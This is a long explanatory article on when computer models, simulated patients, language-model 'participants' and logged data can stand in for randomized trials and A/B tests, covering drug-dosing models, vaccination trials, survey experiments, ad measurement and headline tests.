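Merck's researchers fitted a model of how the body distributes and clears the drug, using data from 2,993 patients in five trials, and simulated blood levels on the new schedule. Overall exposure was about the same as on the old schedule. The peaks were higher, but below those of patients who had taken a much larger dose every two weeks. Earlier trials had also found similar benefits and side effects across at least a fivefold range of doses. If differences in blood level within that range hardly matter, and the new schedule stays inside it, patients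 should do equally well.

The European Commission approved the schedule in March 2019 based on the modeling, but the FDA rejected it in February 2020 (BioSpace, *FDA Rejects Merck’s 6-Week Dosing Schedule for Keytruda*). Merck resubmitted during the COVID-19 pandemic, when halving hospital visits had become urgent. In April 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval, citing the model and early results from a study of the six-weekly schedule in 101 people with advanced melanoma. Tumors had responded in 39 percent of the first 44 patients. The agency added that continued approval might depend on confirmatory trials.

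*Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024) reported a response rate of 50.5 percent among all 101 patients, and blood levels of the drug fell within the range the model had predicted. The lowest level between doses was about 22 percent below that of the usual dose given every three weeks. The study had no group on the three-week schedule, so it can't rule out a modest loss of benefit.

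So the model replaced a comparison between two schedules of a drug that randomized trials had already shown to work. It was a top-down model, fitted to data from thousands of patients who had taken the drug. Nivolumab, a similar drug, got a four-weekly schedule in the same way, with data from 3,817 patients (*Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer*). The nivolumab model predicted peak drug levels 45 percent higher than on the old schedule, but lower than the peaks patients had tolerated in earlier trials.

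Researchers who want to lengthen the gap between infusions further are returning to patients. *How to design a ROCI (Response Over Continuous Intervention) randomised trial* (2026) describes a planned trial of infusions every 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 weeks. Early studies suggest that the drug stays bound to its target for about 18 weeks, which a modeler could already use to argue for the longest gap. The planners want to measure survival instead, because they would accept no meaningful loss of it.

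Regulators can similarly count adult trials as evidence that a drug works in children if the disease runs the same course in both groups and responds to the drug in the same way. To show that the drug works in children, the company then only has to find a dose that gives them the blood levels that worked in adults. FDA guidance from 2019 allows this for partial-onset seizures, which start in one part of the brain, in children aged two and older. Models help choose the doses, but companies still have to measure blood levels in children and study the drug's safety in them. The assumption that children respond like adults was itself based on comparisons of earlier trials in both groups.

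The reasoning in the seizure guidance would have failed for depression. Tricyclic antidepressants help adults, but in trials on children they barely beat a placebo. Only trials on children could show that the reasoning was wrong for depression.

### What the models leave out

A model can only predict a harm that someone has built into it. Some drugs block the electrical channels of heart cells and so trigger a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. Balmus and colleagues describe a 2017 simulation by Passini and colleagues, who tested 62 compounds on 1,213 virtual heart cells. It predicted which compounds were risky with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for experiments on rabbit hearts. That is a good reason to use fewer rabbits. But researchers could build this harm into the model only because drugs already on the market had killed people this way. The simulation would miss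 a drug that harms the heart in a way no one has discovered yet.

The liver model DILIsym has the same strength and limit. Development of telcagepant, a migraine drug, had ended because it damaged the liver. In a simulation with 285 virtual patients, the model correctly flagged telcagepant and predicted less risk from four newer drugs of the same type, which matched the trial results. But the modelers already knew about telcagepant's liver problem, and human data on the newer drugs were available by the time the simulation was published. The model may well catch another drug that damages the liver the way telcagepant did, but finding a new kind of harm is harder.

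Antidepressants again provide an example of a new kind of harm, one that no equation for blood levels would have predicted. In 2004 the FDA pooled trials of newer antidepressants in children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4 percent of those on the drug and 2 percent of those on placebo. Adults over 24 showed no such increase.

Balmus and colleagues note that the in-silico trials they reviewed also leave out patient behavior, such as missed doses, dosing mistakes and the use of other medicines. This can change which treatment looks better. The main advantage of a twice-yearly injection over a daily pill is that patients can't forget it, and a model that assumes everyone takes every pill leaves out that advantage. Boris Kovatchev, one of the UVA/Padova simulator's developers, and his team ran a randomized trial of 72 people to test whether people with diabetes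 would benefit from experimenting with simulations of their own treatment. Those with access to the simulations kept their glucose in the healthy range for more of the day.

Virtual populations can also be less varied than their size suggests. FD-PASS had 164 virtual patients with an average age of 55, but their blood flow came from 17 healthy people with an average age of 28. The team argues that this mismatch had little effect on its findings. That may be right, but simulating more patients would not test it, because their blood flow would come from the same 17 people.

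### Forecasts that trials can check

FD-PASS and VICTRE both tried to match trials that had already finished. Predicting a result before anyone knows it is a stronger test. RCT-DUPLICATE did this for two unfinished trials, and one recent project has also done it.

Angoulvant and colleagues (2025) simulated inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering drug injected twice a year, in 204,691 virtual patients with clogged arteries. They predicted that it would reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 25.2 percent over five years compared with a placebo. The drug's own trials had not yet measured these outcomes. Their model links cholesterol to the growth and rupture of plaques, and they checked it against trials of other cholesterol drugs. Cholesterol is a far better supported surrogate than the extra heartbeats in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, because several kinds of cholesterol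 drug have prevented heart attacks in randomized trials. The prediction is also specific enough that inclisiran's own trials could prove it wrong.

Stine and colleagues (2025) modeled pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the lung's arteries, in 4,909 virtual patients. They calibrated the model to five trials of earlier treatments and tested it on a sixth trial, of the drug treprostinil. The results suggested that patients with particular levels of two signaling molecules would benefit most, and that a trial limited to them would be more likely to succeed. For a rare disease, this could keep a company from running a trial with too many patients who don't benefit to detect an effect, but the company would still need to run a trial.

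Two projects from 2026 tested computer models against real lungs. Grill and colleagues compared a model of where inhaled drugs settle with ten inhalation experiments on six patients, and reported good agreement. Zhou and colleagues modeled individual donated lungs that machines kept working outside the body, and checked the models on 45 lungs. A researcher can treat the real lung and use its model to estimate what would have happened without treatment. This could be a good way to study drugs on organs, but a lung on a machine can't reveal side effects on the immune system, liver or brain.

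### Patients whom trials exclude

Advocates say that virtual trials can include people whom real trials leave out. Frangi and colleagues mention patients with rare diseases, and children, for whom they say some dosing tests would be unethical. The argument is attractive because trials turn away so many patients. The obvious objection is that the model's predictions are least tested for the people who most need them, because nobody has compared the model with outcomes in those patients.

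The most striking new finding of FD-PASS was that the device fails about 16 percentage points more often in people with high blood pressure. The team says human trials could hardly investigate this because recruiting balanced groups is impractical. But the three human trials had already enrolled 235 patients with high blood pressure and 205 without. If the true gap were 16 points, pooling those trials would give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting it. The model was useful here because it gave researchers a reason to look at data they already had.

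Older patients are harder to simulate. Other studies of flow diverters have found more failures in patients over 70, perhaps because the artery's lining grows over the mesh less well with age. FD-PASS does not model that process, so an 80-year-old virtual patient would do as well as a 50-year-old with the same artery and blood flow. A doctor who relied on the simulation would be too optimistic about older patients, whom trials tend to exclude.

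The objection is weaker when researchers know how the excluded group differs and have measured it. Trials often turn away people with failing kidneys, whose bodies clear many drugs slowly. Companies use physiological models to compute how much higher these patients' drug levels will be and to choose lower doses. The kidney's effect on clearance is well understood, and a few blood samples will show whether the computed dose was right. A company can do the same for children or the very old, at far less risk to them than a full trial, if the difference that matters is how they process the drug. Blood samples won't show a difference in how their disease responds to it.

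## Language models in place of study participants

A mechanistic model needs equations, and nobody has an equation that predicts whether a text message will persuade someone to get vaccinated. To simulate that kind of response, researchers use language models instead. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up patterns in how people think and react. They can also answer questions in the role of almost anyone a researcher describes.

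### Making a simulated participant

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated the participants in a Swedish vaccination trial. Their procedure is fairly typical:

1. The prompt tells the model to act as a person with a given profile, which it lists as questions and answers about things like age, income and attitudes to vaccines.
2. It describes the study and what this person received, such as an offer of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated.
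3. It asks about the outcome, here vaccination, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer.
4. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" gets 0.45, the person's chance of vaccination is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45), or 0.40. The researcher can keep that probability or draw a single yes or no from it.

A researcher could then delete the offer from the prompt and ask again. That would give both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, which no experiment on people can do. But the difference between the two answers shows only how the model's answer changes with the text, and people may react differently to the offer.

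### Human-like answers, the right person and the right effect

A simulation can succeed in three ways that people often confuse. Its answers can resemble human answers overall, it can predict what a particular person will do, or it can estimate the treatment effect correctly. Suppose 45 percent of people get vaccinated without a reminder and 50 percent with one. The models in this table are hypothetical.

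| | Vaccinated without the reminder | Vaccinated with it | Effect | Predicts who gets vaccinated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45% | 50% | +5 points | |
| Model A | 47% | 48% | +1 point | fairly well |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | +5 points | no better than chance |
| Model C | 75% | 80% | +5 points | no better than chance |

Model A correctly predicts that people who trust vaccines tend to get them, but it misses most of the reminder's effect. Model B gets the effect exactly right but can't predict which individuals will get vaccinated, so shuffling its answers among the people in each group would leave its row unchanged. Model C's vaccination rates are absurd, but its effect is right because the error is the same in both groups and cancels out.

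A researcher who hasn't yet run the experiment can check the models only against data from people who got no reminder. She would reject Model C and probably choose Model A, even though Model A is the only one that gets the reminder's effect wrong.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found much the same with real data. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual people's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in the treatment effects were twice as large. Li and Ji then chose the best prompt using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. That prompt, which showed the model how similar people had answered, made the estimated effects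 less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on pro-environmental action rose from 8 percentage points to 44.

One reason is that the models infer what people do from what they believe. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers.

Predicting how a particular person will respond is hard even with a lot of data about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and Brucks, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between the twins and the people was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model without the personal answers. By the formula for prognostic scores, a correlation of 0.20 would reduce the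 number of participants an experiment needs by about 4 percent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 behavioral studies with twins, which could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average.

### The record on survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated participants is about treatment effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), covers 469 effects measured on 119,330 people,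 and the correlation is again strong.

A correlation ignores scale, however. If a model exactly doubled every effect, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Researchers could halve its predictions, but they would be assuming that the same factor applies to their own study.

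The correlations were also lower on 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, than on ordinary survey experiments, though they were still comparable to those of expert forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups responded to a treatment.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) ran a larger test with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

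These two rates make simulated significance a poor way to screen ideas. Suppose a health agency has 100 possible reminder messages, of which 20 work. The simulation would flag about 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that don't, so about one in five flagged messages would work, the same proportion as before screening. The screen probably does somewhat better than this, because some of the original null results came from studies too small to detect a real effect. Ranking messages by the size of the simulated effect should also work better than selecting the significant ones, since the *Nature* study found that the sizes carry real information.

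The false alarms arise partly because simulated participants are too much alike. Suppose people rate a policy 5.0 on average without a message and 5.4 with it, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference becomes highly statistically significant. Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, and on that scale the effect grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

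The models of 2026 still have this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested four existing models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 15 social science studies. Their average error was at least 0.8 standard deviations, larger than most effects that social scientists study, and their correlations with the human effects ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. They correctly found no effect in only 2 to 5 of the comparisons where people showed none. Chiron, a model the researchers trained on 63 other studies, correctly found no effect in 14 of these comparisons and reached a correlation of 0.87. However, it predicted effects less often and detected 20 of the real ones, compared with 29 to 31 for the other models.

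### Two vaccination trials

Most of these experiments asked people for opinions, but Batistoni and colleagues looked at verified behavior, using two trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, researchers offered some of 8,286 adults the 200 kronor, gave others messages or exercises, and checked national registers to see who got a first dose. In the Ghanaian trial, researchers showed short videos in more than 200 villages, and some of the videos offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated.

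The team kept 60 percent of each trial for testing the models. Among the Swedish participants in that portion, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The team used GPT-4o and four open models as released, and also trained the open models further on 87,680 records from related vaccination studies, on a pilot containing 20 percent of the trial's own participants, or on both in turn. The table shows each model's estimate of the payment's effect, in percentage points.

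| Model | As released | Trained on related studies | Trained on the pilot | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Training the models on related studies made the estimate worse for three of the four. Those studies included only two cash incentives with a measured effect on behavior, and a labeling error had spoiled the data on one of them. For three of the models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the variation in their predictions, compared with 0.2 percent of the variation in what people did.

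Some of GPT-4o's estimates were far off, although its 4.2 points for the payment looks excellent. It estimated the effect of a prompt about the social impact of vaccination at 5.7 points, while the real effect was 0.1. A researcher using GPT-4o to choose the best intervention would have picked that prompt over the payment. GPT-4o also predicted that cash would lower vaccination in Ghana by 4 to 6 points. Cash raised it by 11 to 13 points, although only the result for the smaller payment was statistically significant.

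Training the models on the pilot corrected their estimates of vaccination rates, which had been wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. More than 80 percent of the estimates for Sweden were as close to the real rates as chance variation among people would allow. The estimates of treatment effects did not improve in the same way, because the models mostly copied the effects in the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models trained on it estimated 1.6 to 2.8. Predicting that none of the five Swedish treatments had any effect would have been about as accurate.

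In Ghana, the prompt named each participant's village, and the models learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. This was of little use for other villages. The pilot was also misleading because it suggested that the larger payment lowered vaccination by 7 points.

Both trials measured their effects imprecisely, so the comparison can't rule out that the pilot-trained models learned something about those effects. The study also covers only one kind of behavior and used models well behind the best of late 2026. The evidence that the models depended on the pilot is still convincing, because their errors followed the pilot's errors in both countries.

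The team also used the simulated answers to make the trial's estimate more precise, with a form of prediction-powered inference. In Sweden, this improved precision by as much as adding up to 15 percent more participants, or about 250 people, to the 1,657 whose outcomes the method used. The gain came from four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and an ordinary regression on the same four answers was within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment.

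The improvement almost disappeared when the team replaced each predicted probability with a single yes or no drawn from it. For the pilot-trained models, the average gain fell from 10 percent to 2 percent. Simulated answers from individual participants were therefore much less useful than the probabilities used to generate them.

In Ghana, the simulated answers gave no detectable gain. The team found that the same budget was far better spent spreading the measured participants across all the available villages instead of concentrating them in 45. This reduced the uncertainty as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people in whole villages would have.

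### Treating models as people or correcting them with people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to use simulated answers. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model matches people in one study and then treats its answers as interchangeable with people's answers in a new, related study. In statistical calibration, the researcher corrects the model with answers from some people in the new study, as prediction-powered inference does.

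Interchangeability requires two things, according to an analysis by Jens Ludwig and colleagues that Hullman's team builds on. The studies used to check the model must not be in its training data, or the check will overstate the model's accuracy on new studies. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study compares. Suppose half the participants get a message, and the model's answers are 1 point too high for them and 1 point too low for the rest. The average error is zero, but the estimated treatment effect is 2 points too large.

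Even a highly accurate model can produce misleading estimates. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled data with 90 percent accuracy. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. A researcher could rule out such errors only by comparing the model with people in the new study, and she would then no longer need to assume that the two match.

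Calibration requires representative participants and a model that was not trained on their answers. Even then, it only slightly reduces the number of participants needed. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas increased the effective size of a sample of 10,000 real decisions by at most 1,275. In another, on social surveys, the gain was up to 14 percent. Together with the 15 percent in Sweden, this suggests that current simulations help about as much as recruiting modestly more participants.

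Calibration also needs enough people to measure the model's error reliably, and that number may be nearly enough to answer the original question without the model. Calibration makes most sense when each participant is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health studies.

### When the result is in the training data

A language model can match an experiment because its training text included the published result, which researchers call leakage. Leakage matters little to researchers who only want to reproduce that experiment, but it makes the match weak evidence that the model can predict experiments nobody has run.

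One problem with using language models as participants is that they can recognize published experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) gave models the instructions from a laboratory experiment on price bubbles and asked them to identify the source. OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all correctly identified the paper's title and authors. While taking part in the simulated market, o3 also mentioned "previous experiments" and named one of the original researchers in its explanations.

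A model can also guess an experiment's purpose without knowing the paper. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested six models on simulations from the research literature, and the models recognized the goal 65 percent of the time. Psychologists often hide a study's purpose because participants who guess it may act as they think the researcher wants. A simulated participant that recognizes a classic experiment may similarly give the textbook answer.

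Leakage makes several encouraging results hard to interpret. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy, but took the experiments from well-known economics papers. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that GPT-4o got the direction of the effect right in three foreign-policy experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons involving groups. One of the three foreign-policy experiments asks people to choose between responses to an epidemic, described in lives saved or lives lost. It is among the most famous experiments in psychology, and the models' training data surely includes many descriptions of it.

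The *Nature* study handled leakage better than most. It checked studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlation stayed high, so leakage can't explain its main result. Such checks are rare. Of 53 studies in a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only that project's work had compared models with people on new scenarios.

Batistoni and colleagues could search OLMo 2's training data because its developers released it. They found the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. Before it was trained further, OLMo 2 still estimated the Swedish payment's effect at close to zero, so a model does not always reproduce a result in its training data. The developers of GPT-4o and Qwen3 have not released their data. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 points matches the figure that the Swedish trial published for all its participants, rather than the 4.7 points among those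 kept for testing, so it is reasonable to suspect that the published result was in GPT-4o's training data.

The cleanest test is to register a model's predictions before a trial starts, as Batistoni and colleagues recommend. Changing a familiar study is also a useful test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even the answers from Centaur, a model tuned on data from psychology experiments.

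### What better models could fix

Some failures come from using a weak model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

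*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment where 522 people judged the accuracy of news headlines, with or without a label from an AI fact-checker. The label accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's, and 17 percent in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. People rated headlines that favored their political side as more accurate, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar bias toward the side it was assigned.

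But that is one experiment, and the false alarms from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that general progress does not stop models from exaggerating. Batistoni and colleagues point to growing evidence that training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes its answers less varied. If so, the way to fix the exaggeration is to train models differently. Chiron's results support this, as do those of Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025). In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, they trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies their best model had not seen, its answers matched the distribution of people's answers 26 percent better than before the training.

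Neither result shows that such training would work for a new intervention on real behavior. Training on related trials did not help in Sweden, perhaps because there were only eight, each with few effects to learn from. Batistoni and colleagues suggest building a collection that pairs descriptions of interventions with their measured effects, and giving models interviews and other text that a regression can't use.

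No model can use information that nobody recorded. In Ghana, people in the same village tended to make the same choice, and the profiles did not include whatever made one village differ from the next. People may also answer the same question differently two weeks later, which limits how well anyone can predict their answers. Wang and Hunt's team found that newer models and richer profiles improved some measures without reliably reducing the number of people a study needs. Leakage is likely to get worse as models' training data covers more experiments.

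Simulated participants can be useful even when their answers are wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses them to find flaws in a questionnaire before real people see it. One draft asked how often people had encountered content made with AI in the past month. A simulated participant unfamiliar with AI answered "Rarely" because she would not recognize such content, while another who knew AI well answered "Often" because he would spot it. The answers depended on how much AI content people notice as well as how much they see, so the tool proposed asking about content they believed came from AI. The researchers could see this flaw whether or not real people would have answered the same way.

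## Simulated customers and logged behaviour in place of A/B tests

Live A/B tests take weeks and use up customer traffic, so companies often start by estimating from logged behavior how a new version would have performed.

### Reweighting the logs

Suppose a music app recommends either a jazz album or a podcast on its home screen. It picks at random, showing the album with probability 0.8 to listeners who seem to like jazz and 0.2 to everyone else. The company is considering recommending the album to everybody. Here is an invented log of ten listeners.

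| Listeners | Recommendation | Chance of that recommendation | How many played it | Weight of each listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 jazz fans | Album | 0.8 | 3 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 1 jazz fan | Podcast | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 other listener | Album | 0.2 | 0 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| 4 other listeners | Podcast | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

Three of the five people who saw the album played it, which suggests a rate of 60 percent. But four of those five were jazz fans, who make up only half of the listeners. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. Each logged outcome gets a weight, which is the probability that the new system would make that recommendation divided by the probability that the old system made it. The general formula, given in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), is:

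estimate = (1/n) × sum of (new probability / logged probability) × outcome

Here the estimate is (3 × 1.25 + 0 × 5)/10, or 37.5 percent. Only one of the five other listeners saw the album, so that person represents all five and has a weight of 5.

This estimate is unbiased because the app assigned the recommendations at random and recorded their probabilities. The log is a randomized experiment with unequal probabilities, which the company reuses to answer a new question. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix deliberately varies some of the artwork and video previews it shows, records the exact probability of each choice, and compares new models on that data without a new A/B test.

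The estimate can still be very imprecise. If the one non-fan who saw the album had played it, the estimate would have been 87.5 percent instead of 37.5. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that in small samples this kind of weighting can often give extremely low or high estimates, a problem that more data fixes.

More data does not help with an option that the app never showed. Suppose the app never recommends the album to people who aren't jazz fans. The log then has no outcomes to weight for them, but the formula still gives 37.5 percent, which assumes that none of them would ever play the album. If 40 percent of them would, the right answer is 57.5 percent. A new feature, price or message has a logged probability of zero for everyone, so weighting can only evaluate new ways of choosing among things customers already see.

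Ad platforms usually have no record of the probability that a given ad was shown. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that at Meta a ranking model's choice passes through auctions, filters and business rules before anyone sees an ad, and nobody logs the resulting odds. They instead train a model on the logs to predict clicks, then replay each candidate ranking system on past visits. They prove a limit on the error. As the data grows, the only error that remains comes from ads that the current system rarely or never shows. They therefore suggest running a live A/B test of a candidate system when too many of its choices would be such ads.

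*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) notes that estimates from logs are far less accurate than A/B tests, so companies already tend to screen candidates with logs and make the final choice with an A/B test.

### Ads and the people who would have bought anyway

If a company doesn't know the odds that each person would be shown an ad, it has to assume that it has recorded everything that affects both who saw the ad and who bought the product. Facebook is a good place to test that assumption because it runs randomized ad experiments and keeps detailed records. In an experiment, people in the control group never see the campaign's ads. When one of those ads would have won the auction for a slot on their screen, Facebook shows them the runner-up instead.

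Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is misleading because the ad system targets likely buyers. People who spend more time online are also more likely to see an ad, and they may buy more online anyway. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million observations to test whether standard adjustment methods could recover the effect of the ads without the control group. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

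*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. It tried propensity scores and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then checks whether people who saw the ad more than predicted also bought more than predicted. The table shows the median increase caused by the ads.

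| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Going by these medians, an advertiser who trusted the better method would think its ads produced almost five times as many extra purchases as they did. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer think the problem lies more in the data than in the model. The state of each auction at that moment decides who sees an ad, and platforms typically don't keep that information. Gordon et al. doubt that advertisers or measurement companies could do better, since few have data as detailed as the study's.

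A newer comparison from Microsoft is more encouraging. In December 2022 the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) estimates the feature's effects using data from the users who chose to turn it on, and checks the results against the experiment. For a general measure of device performance, careful adjustment removed all of the bias. For the outcome the feature was designed to change, the best estimate was a 54 percent fall, compared with 43 percent in the experiment.

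That error was small compared with the effect, so it would not have changed a decision that depended only on the effect's direction. The ads, by contrast, raised purchases by only a few percent, much less than the bias from selecting likely buyers. Young and Dillon also note that the recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the targeted outcome, a warning that analysts could have seen without an experiment. A common check for hidden confounders did not detect the problem, because it tests only whether a hidden factor could eliminate the whole effect.

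*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) uses randomized experiments to predict the effects of other ad campaigns, instead of trying to correct for selection. It treats each of 2,226 randomized ad experiments as one data point and trains a model to predict the measured effect from campaign features, such as budget, click rate and how many people bought soon after clicking. On campaigns outside the training data, the predictions explained 88 percent of the variation in effect per dollar. The usual industry measure, which credits a purchase to the last ad the buyer clicked, explained 19 percent.

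The improvement in decisions was smaller. Decisions based on PIE would have differed from those based on the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 percent for the usual measure. PIE also uses the campaign's own results, so the company has to run the ads first. It removes the need for a control group, but real people still see an untested campaign.

### When a simulated customer can stand in for a real one

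A simulated customer can react to anything the company can describe or show, including things no real customer has seen. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) worked out when such reactions reveal how the same things would affect people. All three work at Spotify, which runs many A/B tests.

A model does not have to behave like a person if there is a reliable way to translate its predictions into human behavior. For example, a company could compare a model's predictions of how often people will click on headlines with the results of its past tests on people.

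| Model's prediction | What people did in past tests |
|---|---|
| 1% click | 1.2% clicked |
| 2% click | 1.6% clicked |
| 3% click | 2.0% clicked |

The model now predicts 1 percent for the current headline and 3 percent for a new one. The new headline's gain is 2 percentage points if those predictions are taken literally, but 0.8 points after translation.

This works only under two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the prediction captures everything about the change that matters for behavior. Among people with the same characteristics X and the same prediction Y*, it makes no further difference which version W they got:

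Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

Suppose the model predicts 3 percent for two headlines, but one is a question and the model doesn't account for readers' dislike of questions. Surrogacy then fails, because the table would give both headlines 2 percent even though readers like the question less.

Comparability means that the link between prediction and behavior in past tests still holds in the new test. If readers have since grown tired of this style of headline, 1.5 percent of people might now click when the prediction is 3 percent.

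The two assumptions together identify the treatment effect. The translation, μ(x, y*), is the average human outcome in past tests among people with characteristics x and prediction y*.

1. In a randomized test on people, the average outcome under a version equals the average among the people who got it.
2. Sort those people by their characteristics and predictions. By surrogacy, the average outcome in each group is μ, whichever version they got. So the average outcome under a version is the average of μ over the predictions that the version produces.
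3. By comparability, the same μ holds in the new test. The company can therefore generate predictions for the new versions and translate them without new human outcomes.
4. The treatment effect is the difference between the two translated averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[μ(X, Y*) | new version] − E[μ(X, Y*) | old version]

Surrogacy failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, because the count of extra heartbeats missed the way the drugs killed patients.

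### Upworthy's headlines

Persson and his co-workers tried this on real data from Upworthy, a website that got most of its readers through Facebook. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The team picked the 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times. The team averaged these predictions, then corrected the averages using the clicks in other Upworthy tests.

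| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 points | 39% |
| Linear correction | −0.056 points | 48% |
| Flexible correction (random forest) | −0.079 points | 68% |
| Flexible correction (boosted trees) | −0.072 points | 62% |

The raw predictions got the direction of the effect right but much of its size wrong. A linear correction, which can only stretch and shift the predictions, helped a little, but its estimate still differed significantly from the human one. The flexible corrections, which can follow a curved relationship, gave estimates statistically indistinguishable from the human effect.

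The flexible methods recovered only about two-thirds of the effect, although Persson and colleagues describe them as closing the gap. The comparison was also lenient, because with this much noise the random forest could have recovered only half of the human effect and still passed. It seems that flexible correction worked better than the alternatives, but that nobody can tell from 417 tests how much of the error it left.

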